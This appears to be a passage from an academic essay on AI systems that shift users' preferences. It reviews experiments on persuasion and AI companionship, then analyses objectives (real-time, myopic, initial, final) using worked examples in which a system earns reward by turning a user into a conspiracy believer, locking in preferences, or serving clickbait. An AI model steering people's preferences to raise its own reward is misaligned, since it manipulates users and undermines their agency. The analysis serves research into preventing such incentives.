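The clearest evidence of an AI changing people's minds concerns beliefs. For *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In an experiment with 903 people, some then discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, which argued against it, while others talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. Confidence fell by 14.6 points in the first group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points in the second. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the AI's arguments caused about 13 points of the first group's fall.

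An earlier experiment, with 1,290 people and an older model, tested which features of the conversation mattered. The ordinary version lowered confidence by 10.9 points. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference, nor did halving the length of its replies. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences, so the other features may have smaller effects.

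These people therefore pass the test for a changed belief, since relevant facts persuaded them and most other things made little difference. In the original 2024 trial by the same three researchers, the effect was still there after two months. It also doesn't seem to depend on deference to machines. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boissin and others in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

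None of this measured what people wanted, and someone who doubts a theory more than before may still enjoy videos about it. Most of those who started above the midpoint of the scale also remained believers, although 23% ended below it. Showing Bob the evidence might reduce the conflict between his selves, but these results suggest that some conflict would often remain.

### Attitudes towards the AI itself

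Other experiments have followed people for longer and asked about their attitudes to AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, a second group's had a user profile based on a survey, and a third group's had only the current conversation.

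People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. By the end, they were also more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness, but it made people slightly less willing to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, compared with the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them.

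The study measured attitudes and perceptions, and we can't tell from it how much of the overall change was due to AI. Every group used a chatbot, so the random assignment isolates only the effect of personalisation. Regular use may well have caused the rest, but so might five days of thinking about relationships, or growing used to the questionnaire. More worryingly, two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the group with survey profiles did not. Something about how the chatbot worked evidently affected this, but without a group that used no AI, we can't say how much chatbots reduce people's willingness to turn to each other.

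### Wanting more of what they like less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour, which included expressing feelings, claiming to have had experiences and showing interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and the participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

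At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. They had also reported more sadness when conversations ended. Across the study, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version rather than a cold one. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health over the month.

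The experiment also measured beliefs. Users of the warm versions were 11 points more inclined to think that AI seems conscious and 5 points more inclined to think that it really is conscious.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we can attribute these differences to the AI's manner. But everybody used an AI, as in the Google DeepMind study, so the differences don't measure the effect of using an AI compared with not using one. In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on their intentions a month later. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

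Of the results in these experiments, the stronger intention to seek AI companionship comes closest to a changed basic preference, but a changed belief could also explain it. Users of the warm versions felt better understood than users of the cold ones, so they may have wanted more companionship because of what they believed about the AI. A developer who relied on their ratings of each conversation would conclude that the appeal of a warm AI was fading, and would miss the growing demand for it that asking users what they wanted next would reveal.

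## Judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment

When Alice's assistant orders dinner, the person who eats it is the Alice of that evening, so it seems natural to let her judge the order. The real-time objective applies this idea to a whole interaction. Each step gets the score that the person gives it in the evaluative state they are in when the AI acts, and the AI maximises the expected sum:

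$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The main argument for this objective is that a person enjoys or suffers a moment as the self living through it, while their earlier selves only anticipate it and their later selves only remember it. The objective also avoids binding people to preferences they have outgrown, so if Alice loses interest in jazz, the system stops playing it. It is also convenient, because developers can collect the scores from ratings or clicks during the interaction, without asking anyone to imagine having different preferences. Long-horizon recommender systems do roughly this.

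But the argument only supports a view about which preferences should be used to judge each moment. The objective also adds the judgements together, and a system can raise the total by changing the preferences a person will use to judge later moments.

### Bob over longer interactions

Over two steps, as shown earlier, a system with the real-time objective leaves Bob alone. One more step reverses this.

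| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −100 |
| 2 | +20 | 0 |
| 3 | +30 | +100 |
| 10 | +100 | +800 |

Natural Bob judges the first step, so showing him content then loses 110 points (−100 instead of +10). Influenced Bob judges every later step and gives content +100, which is 90 points more than natural Bob would have given inaction. Two later steps more than make up for the first loss. Over $H$ steps, inaction totals $10H$ and constant influence totals $100H - 200$, so influence scores higher from three steps on. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because starting later gives up some of the gain and stopping early earns −100 from influenced Bob.

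Natural Bob also objects to all those later steps. He would score ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000 in total, but only the first step's −100 counts, because Bob no longer has those preferences by the second step.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same incentive in systems that choose what people read and watch. A system trained over a long horizon does better if its users' preferences shift towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Influenced Bob is easier to satisfy in this sense, because the system can get up to +100 a step from him, compared with up to +10 from natural Bob.

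### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers DR-MDPs that meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and exactly two evaluative states. The person starts in $\theta_A$ and can move to $\theta_B$.
- Nothing is random.
- The person moves to $\theta_B$ only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a particular world state, which it is able to reach.
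- The change is irreversible.

Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average real-time score per step when the AI follows policy $\pi$, starting from world state $s$ and evaluative state $\theta$. If $r_t$ is the real-time score for step $t$, then

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1}}{n}$$

Let $s'$ be the world state just after the influencing action, and let $\Pi_A$ be the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$ satisfy

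$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_B) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_A} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_A) > \epsilon$$

If a system can change a person into someone who gives higher scores on average than the original person ever would, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive, and a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

In the proof, the AI can reach the point of influence in a fixed number of steps, so its loss on the way is also fixed. After that, its gain over any policy that leaves the person unchanged grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and eventually exceeds that loss.

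The theorem does not apply to Bob's case because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If his change were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

"Sufficiently long" can be very long or quite short. Suppose influenced Bob gave conspiracy content only +11, one point more than natural Bob gives a quiet step. The system would need 111 later steps to recover the 110 points it lost at the start. That would take a service that acts once a day under four months, and an app that plays short videos perhaps an afternoon.

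On its own, the theorem is no objection to the real-time objective, because the same condition holds for a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first month of scales and then loves playing for life, and most people would want the teacher to persist. But the condition depends only on how high the changed person's scores are, not on how the change came about. Kanwal and Tran make this criticism of any definition of alignment based solely on satisfying expressed preferences. Such a definition cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

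### Two selves who agree, and a system that overrules both

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which neither of the person's two selves approves of what the system does, whereas one of Bob's does. The AI can again either do nothing or influence the person, who changes and recovers in the same way as Bob.

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self's score for the step | +5 | 0 |
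| Changed self's score for the step | +25 | +20 |

Both selves rate every step 5 points higher if the system does nothing. Always doing nothing is therefore optimal by both standards, so this DR-MDP is not normatively ambiguous. But the changed self rates everything 20 points higher than the original self does, so a system with the real-time objective keeps the person changed for as long as possible and does nothing only at the last step. The totals over three steps are as follows.

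| Who judges | Do nothing three times | Influence, influence, do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is present at each step | 15 | 45 |
| Original self throughout | 15 | 5 |
| Changed self throughout | 75 | 65 |

The real-time total triples, although both selves rate the outcome 10 points lower.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that someone could draw the opposite conclusion from this example, that the AI should move the person into the state where everything scores higher. They think it should respect the person's autonomy instead, because the person's different selves agree that it should do nothing. This seems right unless the scores directly measure happiness, and even then it is awkward to argue for moving the person when the happier self would also prefer that the AI had done nothing.

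An AI that learns its goal while acting on it can go wrong in much the same way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10 to an agent with that goal, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1. Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever goal the agent ends up with. The agent still asks her, because it scores 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father. But asking the father would score higher when both choices are judged by the banker goal (10 against 9) or both by the doctor goal (1 against 0).

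Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can shift, on average, the reward function it ends up with. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of self-defeating choice. Their agent judges everything by the goal it finally learns, so it does not have the real-time objective, but both systems go wrong because they compare scores from different standards and their actions determine which standard applies.

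### The defence that the numbers may be right

A defender of the real-time objective can accept the arithmetic and deny that it is a problem. According to the table, influenced Bob gets ten times as much from a step of conspiracy content as natural Bob gets from a quiet step. If that is true, turning him into a conspiracy theorist improves his life. On this view, we find the conclusion repugnant only because we don't believe the table's numbers.

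Carroll and colleagues reply that the condition "if the numbers are right" includes several contested assumptions. One, discussed earlier, is that an interaction's value is the sum of the scores for its steps. Another is inter-self comparison, the assumption that 100 points from influenced Bob and 100 points from natural Bob represent the same amount of value.

The real-time objective needs a strong form of this assumption. Suppose we subtract 100 from both of influenced Bob's scores, so that he gives 0 to conspiracy content and −200 to quiet steps. He still wants the same thing just as strongly, because the gap between the two options is still 200. But constant influence now totals −100 at every horizon, so the system leaves him alone. In the case of the two selves who agree, subtracting 20 from the changed self's scores also removes the incentive. The system's behaviour therefore depends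 on where each self's zero lies, which doesn't affect what any of them prefers.

Common methods of learning from people's choices don't supply this zero. Under the Boltzmann formula described earlier, the probability that someone chooses a burger over a salad depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score a person gives in one evaluative state would not change any predicted choice. Asking Bob for ratings from −100 to +100 does produce a zero, but we would have to assume that he uses the scale the same way before and after he changes.

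Even with a common scale, each score has to be an accurate judgement of its own moment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. Natural Bob's −100 might consist of 20 points for an unpleasant video and 80 for his fear of becoming someone who enjoys such videos. If a developer removes the 80 because it concerns later moments, influence becomes worthwhile from two steps on instead of three. If the developer leaves it in, natural Bob helps judge moments that, according to the argument for the real-time objective, someone else should judge.

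People are also tired or distracted at some moments. Keswani and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be right to discount the scores from those moments, but a developer who does so is no longer judging each moment by the preferences the person holds at the time.

The defender might try to avoid Bob's result by saying that natural Bob's scores are simply too mild. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for him, he should object more strongly when more of his life is at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting, in which each self chooses its scores to get its way, and that the process never settles. Here is how it goes over ten steps, where inaction totals +100 and constant influence +800:

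1. Natural Bob lowers his score for conspiracy content from −100 to −801. Constant influence now totals +99, so inaction wins.
2. Influenced Bob raises his own score for it from +100 to +101. He judges nine steps, so the total rises by 9 to +108 and influence wins.
3. Natural Bob goes down to −810, influenced Bob up to +102, and so on without end.

Limiting the size of scores would stop the escalation, but it would not make either self report honestly. If both selves report the limits of ±100, the system gets +100 at every step by keeping Bob as he is, and loses 200 points in total by changing him. It therefore preserves whichever Bob it meets first, regardless of how much either self cares.

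None of this proves that the real-time objective is wrong. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the scale and the reports might reasonably accept what the objective implies for Bob. But defending the objective requires those reasons, and the scores don't provide them.

### Looking only one step ahead

Since the incentive to change Bob comes from the later steps, an obvious remedy is to make the system ignore them. The myopic objective does this by using a horizon of 1 at every step. The AI takes whichever action the person, as they are now, would score highest:

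$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a, s_{t+1})\right]$$

A myopic system still judges the present moment by the present self's preferences, but it doesn't sum over later moments, so Bob's later selves can't outweigh natural Bob. It compares +10 with −100 and leaves him alone, however long the interaction lasts.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the general argument for this remedy. Changing the people a system deals with can improve only its future performance, so a system that ignores the future has no incentive to change them. They distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. They usually favour removing the incentive, because a system that tried to preserve preferences might stop people from changing their minds in response to good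 arguments.

Myopia makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that looks only one step ahead orders Alice's burger whenever she wants one, and the piano teacher gives up in the first week. Myopia also doesn't help Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, because it shows him the content he wants at every step and he never recovers.

More importantly, myopia doesn't reliably prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues show this with clickbait. A reader who still trusts a recommender system scores a clickbait headline higher than ordinary news, but reading the article leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, and they give lower scores from then on. The following numbers are illustrative and assume that the reader's trust never returns.

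| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader's score | 2 | 3 |
| Disillusioned reader's score | 1 | 0 |

A myopic system shows the trusting reader clickbait because it scores 3 points immediately, while news scores 2. The reader is disillusioned from the next step on, and each remaining step brings only 1 point. Over ten steps the system collects $3 + 9 \times 1 = 12$ points, while showing news throughout would have brought 20. The argument for myopia does not account for the possibility that an action chosen for its immediate effect may also change the person, even if the system did not plan the change.

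In this example, a longer planning horizon solves the problem. A system that plans for all ten steps shows nine items of news and then one of clickbait, because no later step depends on the user's trust, for a total of 21. A system that plans only two steps ahead but replans after every step always has another step to consider, so it shows news for as long as it runs. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, with some success.

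### Incentives that come and go with the horizon

A longer horizon can therefore either encourage or discourage influence. It gives a system time to carry out influence that takes many steps and to recover any score lost in the process. It can also let the system take into account that some influence will lower its scores later. Carroll and colleagues show that all of these effects can occur in a single case, using an example in which the system must commit at the start to either always doing nothing or always influencing.

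The original self gives +1 to each step of inaction and −10 to each step of influence. It takes two steps of influence to change the person, so the system loses 20 points before it gains anything. The changed self then enjoys the influence, but a little less each time, with scores of +9, +8, +7 and so on down through zero. For $H > 2$, the total for influence is

$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1} (11 - t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

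and the total for inaction is simply $H$.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | do nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | do nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | influence |
| 11 | 11 | 25 | influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | do nothing |

The incentive appears at horizon 6 and disappears at horizon 16. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive at either, and might wrongly assume the horizons in between were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but at no even one. They consider such cases contrived, and expect most real kinds of influence to switch between optimal and suboptimal only a few times as the horizon grows.

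Real products can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. If a video service lengthens its system's horizon to get rid of clickbait, it may become possible and profitable for the system to form addictive habits in users, which takes longer. Shortening the horizon again could bring back the clickbait. Choosing a horizon therefore means deciding which kinds of influence to risk, and doing this well requires knowing how people respond to the particular product.

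### Systems that are less short-sighted than they look

A system's horizon is also hard to determine. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A myopic agent should therefore defect, and the ordinary learning algorithms they tried almost always did.

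They then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Every learner was still designed to maximise only the current round's reward. But those that cooperated did better over time, so the selection step copied them, and in large populations the agents often ended up cooperating. This happened even when selection took place after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates in one round is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, and so is receiving the benefit. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, sometimes failed the test even without selection. In three of five runs, the supposedly myopic agent cooperated 80–90% of the time.

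The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender trained to predict clicks. They built the simulation so that showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, so some drift was inevitable. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks better, but its users' interests also drifted faster and further. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender. These were small simulations with no human users, but they show that a developer can alter a system's effective horizon without changing its objective.

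Ordinary retraining can have the same result. Many recommender systems pick items one at a time, choosing the one with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure such as total viewing time in a session. The company then collects data on how people responded, retrains the predictor and deploys it again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard method for long-horizon planning, even though picking one item at a time looks myopic. Retraining the predictor estimates how well the current policy does in the long run, and picking the item with the highest prediction improves on that policy.

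To see how the loop works in Bob's case, suppose each session has three steps and the long-term measure is the sum of his real-time scores for the rest of the session. Suppose also that the system at first does nothing, apart from occasional random experiments that provide data.

1. After the first retraining, the system predicts −190 for showing natural Bob content at the start, because in the existing data it usually did nothing afterwards, which influenced Bob hated. It predicts +30 for doing nothing, so it still leaves natural Bob alone. But the experiments also show that once Bob is influenced, more content works better than stopping, so the system starts doing that.
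2. The next round of data reflects this new behaviour. Showing natural Bob content at the start is now followed by two steps that influenced Bob scores at +100 each. The prediction for it rises from −190 to +100, which beats +30, and the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The system planned only one action at a time, but it predicted a long-term measure, and retraining passed the later rewards back to the first step. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system may be that of the longest-term measure it optimises, but only if its predictions are accurate enough. Real user populations keep changing, and companies filter and reorder recommendations before showing them, so it is not yet known how closely deployed systems approach the long-horizon optimum.

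## Judging the whole interaction by the first or the last preferences

A system with the real-time objective gains by changing Bob because his later selves supply most of the scores. The initial objective leaves those selves out and judges every step by the preferences the person holds at the start:

$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

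If later preferences never count, the AI should gain nothing by changing them. It also seems fairer to rely on the preferences people bring to a system, since the system can't yet have shaped them. The objective works as intended in Bob's case. Over three steps, natural Bob gives +30 to inaction and −300 to constant conspiracy content, so the system chooses inaction. A longer interaction widens the gap.

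But later preferences can affect the total even if they aren't used for scoring. They influence what the person does next, and satisfying a person's preferences sometimes changes them.

### Keeping people as they were

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. Influenced Bob judges every step, and over three steps he gives +300 to constant conspiracy content and −300 to inaction. The system therefore keeps showing him conspiracy content. If the system had done nothing, he would have returned to his natural state after one step. This is lock-in, where the AI keeps a person in an evaluative state they would otherwise have left.

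Carroll and colleagues point out that the system would also undo a recovery. Suppose Bob returns to his natural state despite the content. He now scores seeing any more of it at −100, but the system still uses the scores he gave when he started, so it shows him more and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist.

Lock-in can harm people who start with ordinary problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences once and then train it to satisfy them over many conversations. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

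In Bob's case lock-in is a by-product, because the content that influenced Bob likes also happens to keep him influenced. A system can also have an incentive to prevent preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot and a human player make soup together. The player wants a high score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. At first they enjoy only delivering finished soups. Then they notice that they could easily carry an onion to the pot, which would help the team. But this would make them enjoy handling onions, and they would later spend less time on deliveries, the only job they enjoy under their initial preferences. A robot that optimises those initial preferences therefore has an incentive to stop them from putting the onion in the pot.

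### Derek gets his wish

Optimising for a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet. He won't pursue poetry on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it.

Carroll and colleagues have unhappy Derek give −10 to each step he spends as a poet. The other numbers here are illustrative.

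| | A step as a poet | A step not as a poet |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek's score | +10 | 0 |
| Unhappy Derek's score | −10 | 0 |

Derek starts out ambitious and not writing. If the assistant encourages him, he is an unhappy poet at the next step. If it does nothing, he is not a poet at the next step, and he has his old ambition. Over three steps, the totals are as follows. (The last column uses the final objective, introduced below.)

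| Assistant's actions | Initial | Real-time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing, nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| encourage, encourage, encourage | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| encourage, encourage, nothing | +20 | −20 | +20 |

A system with the initial objective encourages Derek at the first two steps, because ambitious Derek gives +10 to each step of poetry that follows. The objective doesn't reward making him unhappy, but he can't be a poet without becoming unhappy. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive, and the influence moves him away from the initial preferences used to evaluate it.

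The initial total also stays the same however unhappy Derek becomes, because it doesn't use unhappy Derek's scores. If we change his −10 to −1,000, the real-time total for encouraging him falls to −2,000, but the initial total is still +20. Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable for an AI to lead someone into constant unhappiness for a goal they no longer have. This seems right even if we reject the real-time objective, since we can care about a person's misery without thinking that an AI should maximise the sum of their momentary scores.

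Another of their examples doesn't depend on the user having an unusual temperament. A user drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His original self gives the result a perfect score of 0, while the anxious self who lives with it gives it −5.

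### Planning again from the current preferences

A natural repair is to update the judge. At every step, the system makes a new plan using the preferences the person holds at that moment, takes the first action of that plan, and then starts again:

$$a_t \text{ is the first action of a plan that maximises } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})\right]$$

Here $H$ is how far ahead each plan looks, which can be shorter than the whole interaction. With $H = 1$ this is the myopic objective. With a longer horizon the system can still pursue long-term goals, but it drops them once the person does.

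Replanning makes the system respond to changes that have already happened. If Bob slips back into his natural state, a replanning system stops showing him conspiracy content. It also helps the clickbait reader from the earlier example, who gave clickbait 3 points and news 2 while still trusting. A system that keeps the initial objective shows ten items of clickbait and counts 30 points, although the reader is disillusioned after the first item and gives the other nine 0. A replanning system shows clickbait once and then switches to news.

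But, like a myopic system, it does not prevent lock-in. If Bob is influenced when he arrives, each new plan keeps him that way. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about periodically retraining a system on people's latest preferences. Someone the system has locked in may repeat that they want to stay as they are.

Replanning also fails Derek in a new way. Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the assistant encourages him. At the next step, unhappy Derek wants to stop, so it does nothing. His ambition then returns, and the assistant encourages him again. Over ten steps, he takes up poetry five times and spends five steps as an unhappy poet. Ambitious Derek scores this +50, but would have scored steady encouragement +90. Unhappy Derek scores it −50, but would have scored inaction 0. This happens because the system plans as if it will keep optimising Derek's current preferences, even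 though it will abandon them as soon as they change.

### Judging by hindsight

We could instead wait and use the last preferences. The final objective judges every step by the evaluative state the person ends up in:

$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Judging the whole interaction by the last preferences relies on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. They know how things turned out, and they have often had time to refine what they want. Developers do something similar when they train a system on ratings that people give after seeing its output.

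The problem with judging the interaction by the final preferences is that the AI can choose them. With Bob, this takes only one step. Doing nothing earns +10 from natural Bob, while showing him conspiracy content earns +100 from the influenced Bob who results. The final objective ignores natural Bob's −100 for that step, which the real-time objective at least counted.

In Derek's table, the best policy under the final objective is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. He spends two steps as an unhappy poet, and then his ambition returns and he looks back on those steps with approval. The system gets +20 even though Derek never enjoys being a poet, because stopping restores the only version of him that approves of what it did.

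*Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) describes a pill that makes a person the willing slave of a wicked master. They will be miserable, but the pill also makes them prefer whatever happens to anything that could have happened instead. If we ask them afterwards whether they would rather have lived differently, they will say no. Bricker concludes that preferring your own life to the alternatives doesn't show that you chose well.

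The final objective doesn't recommend this pill, because it compares how highly each possible final self scores their own life, and the slave's score is low. But it would recommend another pill that Bricker describes, which makes people completely satisfied with whatever happens to them. Bricker resists this conclusion by suggesting that such a sharp break in preferences amounts to death, so that the satisfied person afterwards would be somebody else. Even if that is true of the pill, it doesn't apply to Alice, because her assistant soothed her gradually and nobody would say that she had died.

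### "I'll be glad I did it"

Still, we often make decisions by thinking about how we will see them later, and this usually seems sensible. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when it is. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. Her reconstruction of the reasoning goes roughly like this:

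1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad that I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse at judging what is valuable, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Premise 1 already rules out some bad cases. In Harman's example, a drug would lead her to make terrible choices and feel very happy with them. She would be glad to have taken it, but her gladness would be unreasonable. Bob's case is similar if his enthusiasm depends on believing false claims. The final objective has no such safeguard, because it counts influenced Bob's +100 regardless of how he came to give it.

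A developer could count the final self's approval only if it is reasonable and well informed. Harman's main objection, that premise 2 is false, would still apply. Her example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about having a child. If she has one, she will love that child and so be glad that she didn't wait. Harman thinks this gladness would be entirely reasonable, even if the mother recognises that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. But there is no child yet for the girl to love, so it would be unreasonable for her to prefer conceiving now.

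Harman explains this by contrasting preferences with beliefs. It can make sense to defer to a better-informed future self about what to believe, because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change. Reasonable preferences, however, depend partly on whom we love and what we have become, both of which change. So being glad of a choice later is good evidence for it only when the gladness indicates that the choice was the best one, as it did with the paper.

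Her other main example, which is more controversial, concerns parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They will later love the deaf adult their child has become and be glad of their decision. Harman believes they should choose the implant, because she thinks it is worse to be deaf. Many deaf people would dispute this. But her objection to premise 2 needs only the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to prefer leaving the baby deaf now.

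The reasoning can also support incompatible choices. If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman denies that this makes both choices fine, because conceiving at fourteen would still be a mistake. To break the tie under the final objective, we would have to work out which mother would be gladder, and that requires a way to compare the strength of two different selves' feelings.

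*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) discusses a closely related case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to value having that child more than having any other, including the healthier child she could have had. Pettigrew approaches such choices by combining a person's past, present and future values, with a weight for each. Deborah's future love can then be one consideration among several, whereas the final objective would judge her choice by that love alone.

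He also describes a case in which someone can't decide by asking which choice she will later be glad she made, because she will regret either one. Cheragh has a novel in mind that would meet her current literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise, and she will think the novel isn't good enough and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

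Hindsight is more convincing when every possible later self would give the same verdict. Harman considers the principle that you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. None of her examples counts against this principle, and she leaves open whether it is true. It could support a piano teacher who persists through a month of scales the pupil hates, if the pupil would later regret having given up. It doesn't settle Bob's case, because he would approve of whatever the system did.

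### Alice and the young Russian nobleman

The initial objective evaluates the whole interaction by the preferences Alice had at the start, when she was worried about her health. The assistant refuses her later request for fast food, as she originally asked. But it also refuses if her doctor has since told her that an occasional burger is fine, unless her original preferences made an exception for this. The result also depends on when she started using the app. If she had started when she didn't care about her health, the assistant would have kept ordering burgers after she began to worry.

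Under the final objective, the assistant steers Alice towards whichever final preferences would lead her to score the whole interaction highest. If she would give a higher score as a contented burger-eater than as a healthy eater, the assistant soothes her worries. It might instead persuade her to love salad if that would leave her more satisfied. Neither her first instruction nor her later request for a burger counts in itself.

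Parfit's best-known example of a conflict between selves, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes the earlier self's claim much stronger. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can agree to revoke. He then makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man he becomes as someone else. Parfit thought it would be understandable if she later felt that she had made her promise to the young man and that her middle-aged husband couldn't release her from it.

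If an AI assistant took the wife's place, it would keep the promise under the initial objective. Under the final objective, it would work out which version of the older man would be most satisfied. It could encourage him to become a contented landowner and help him keep the estates, or it could keep him a socialist and give them away. The young man would be appalled that the assistant even considered the first plan, and the older man might object just as strongly to the second.

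His arrangement is also more limited than the initial objective, because it binds him on one question and otherwise leaves his older self free. A system with the initial objective would apply his youthful preferences to everything, including his choice of friends and books. If his future decisions could affect the land, it might try to control his politics as well. The document reduces that incentive because the land will go to the peasants whatever he comes to believe, so the assistant doesn't need to protect his beliefs to protect the gift.

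### When an earlier self has authority

A person's earlier preferences can seem to have no authority at all over what she should do now. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she recently lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. It would be odd for her to join the band merely because she used to want to be a musician.

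According to the simplest form of Parfit's present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. Parfit contrasted this with the self-interest theory, on which people should care equally about every part of their lives. He objected that the self-interest theory makes a person's reasons depend on who they are but not on what time it is. If people may give special weight to their own aims, it is unclear why they may not also give special weight to their present ones.

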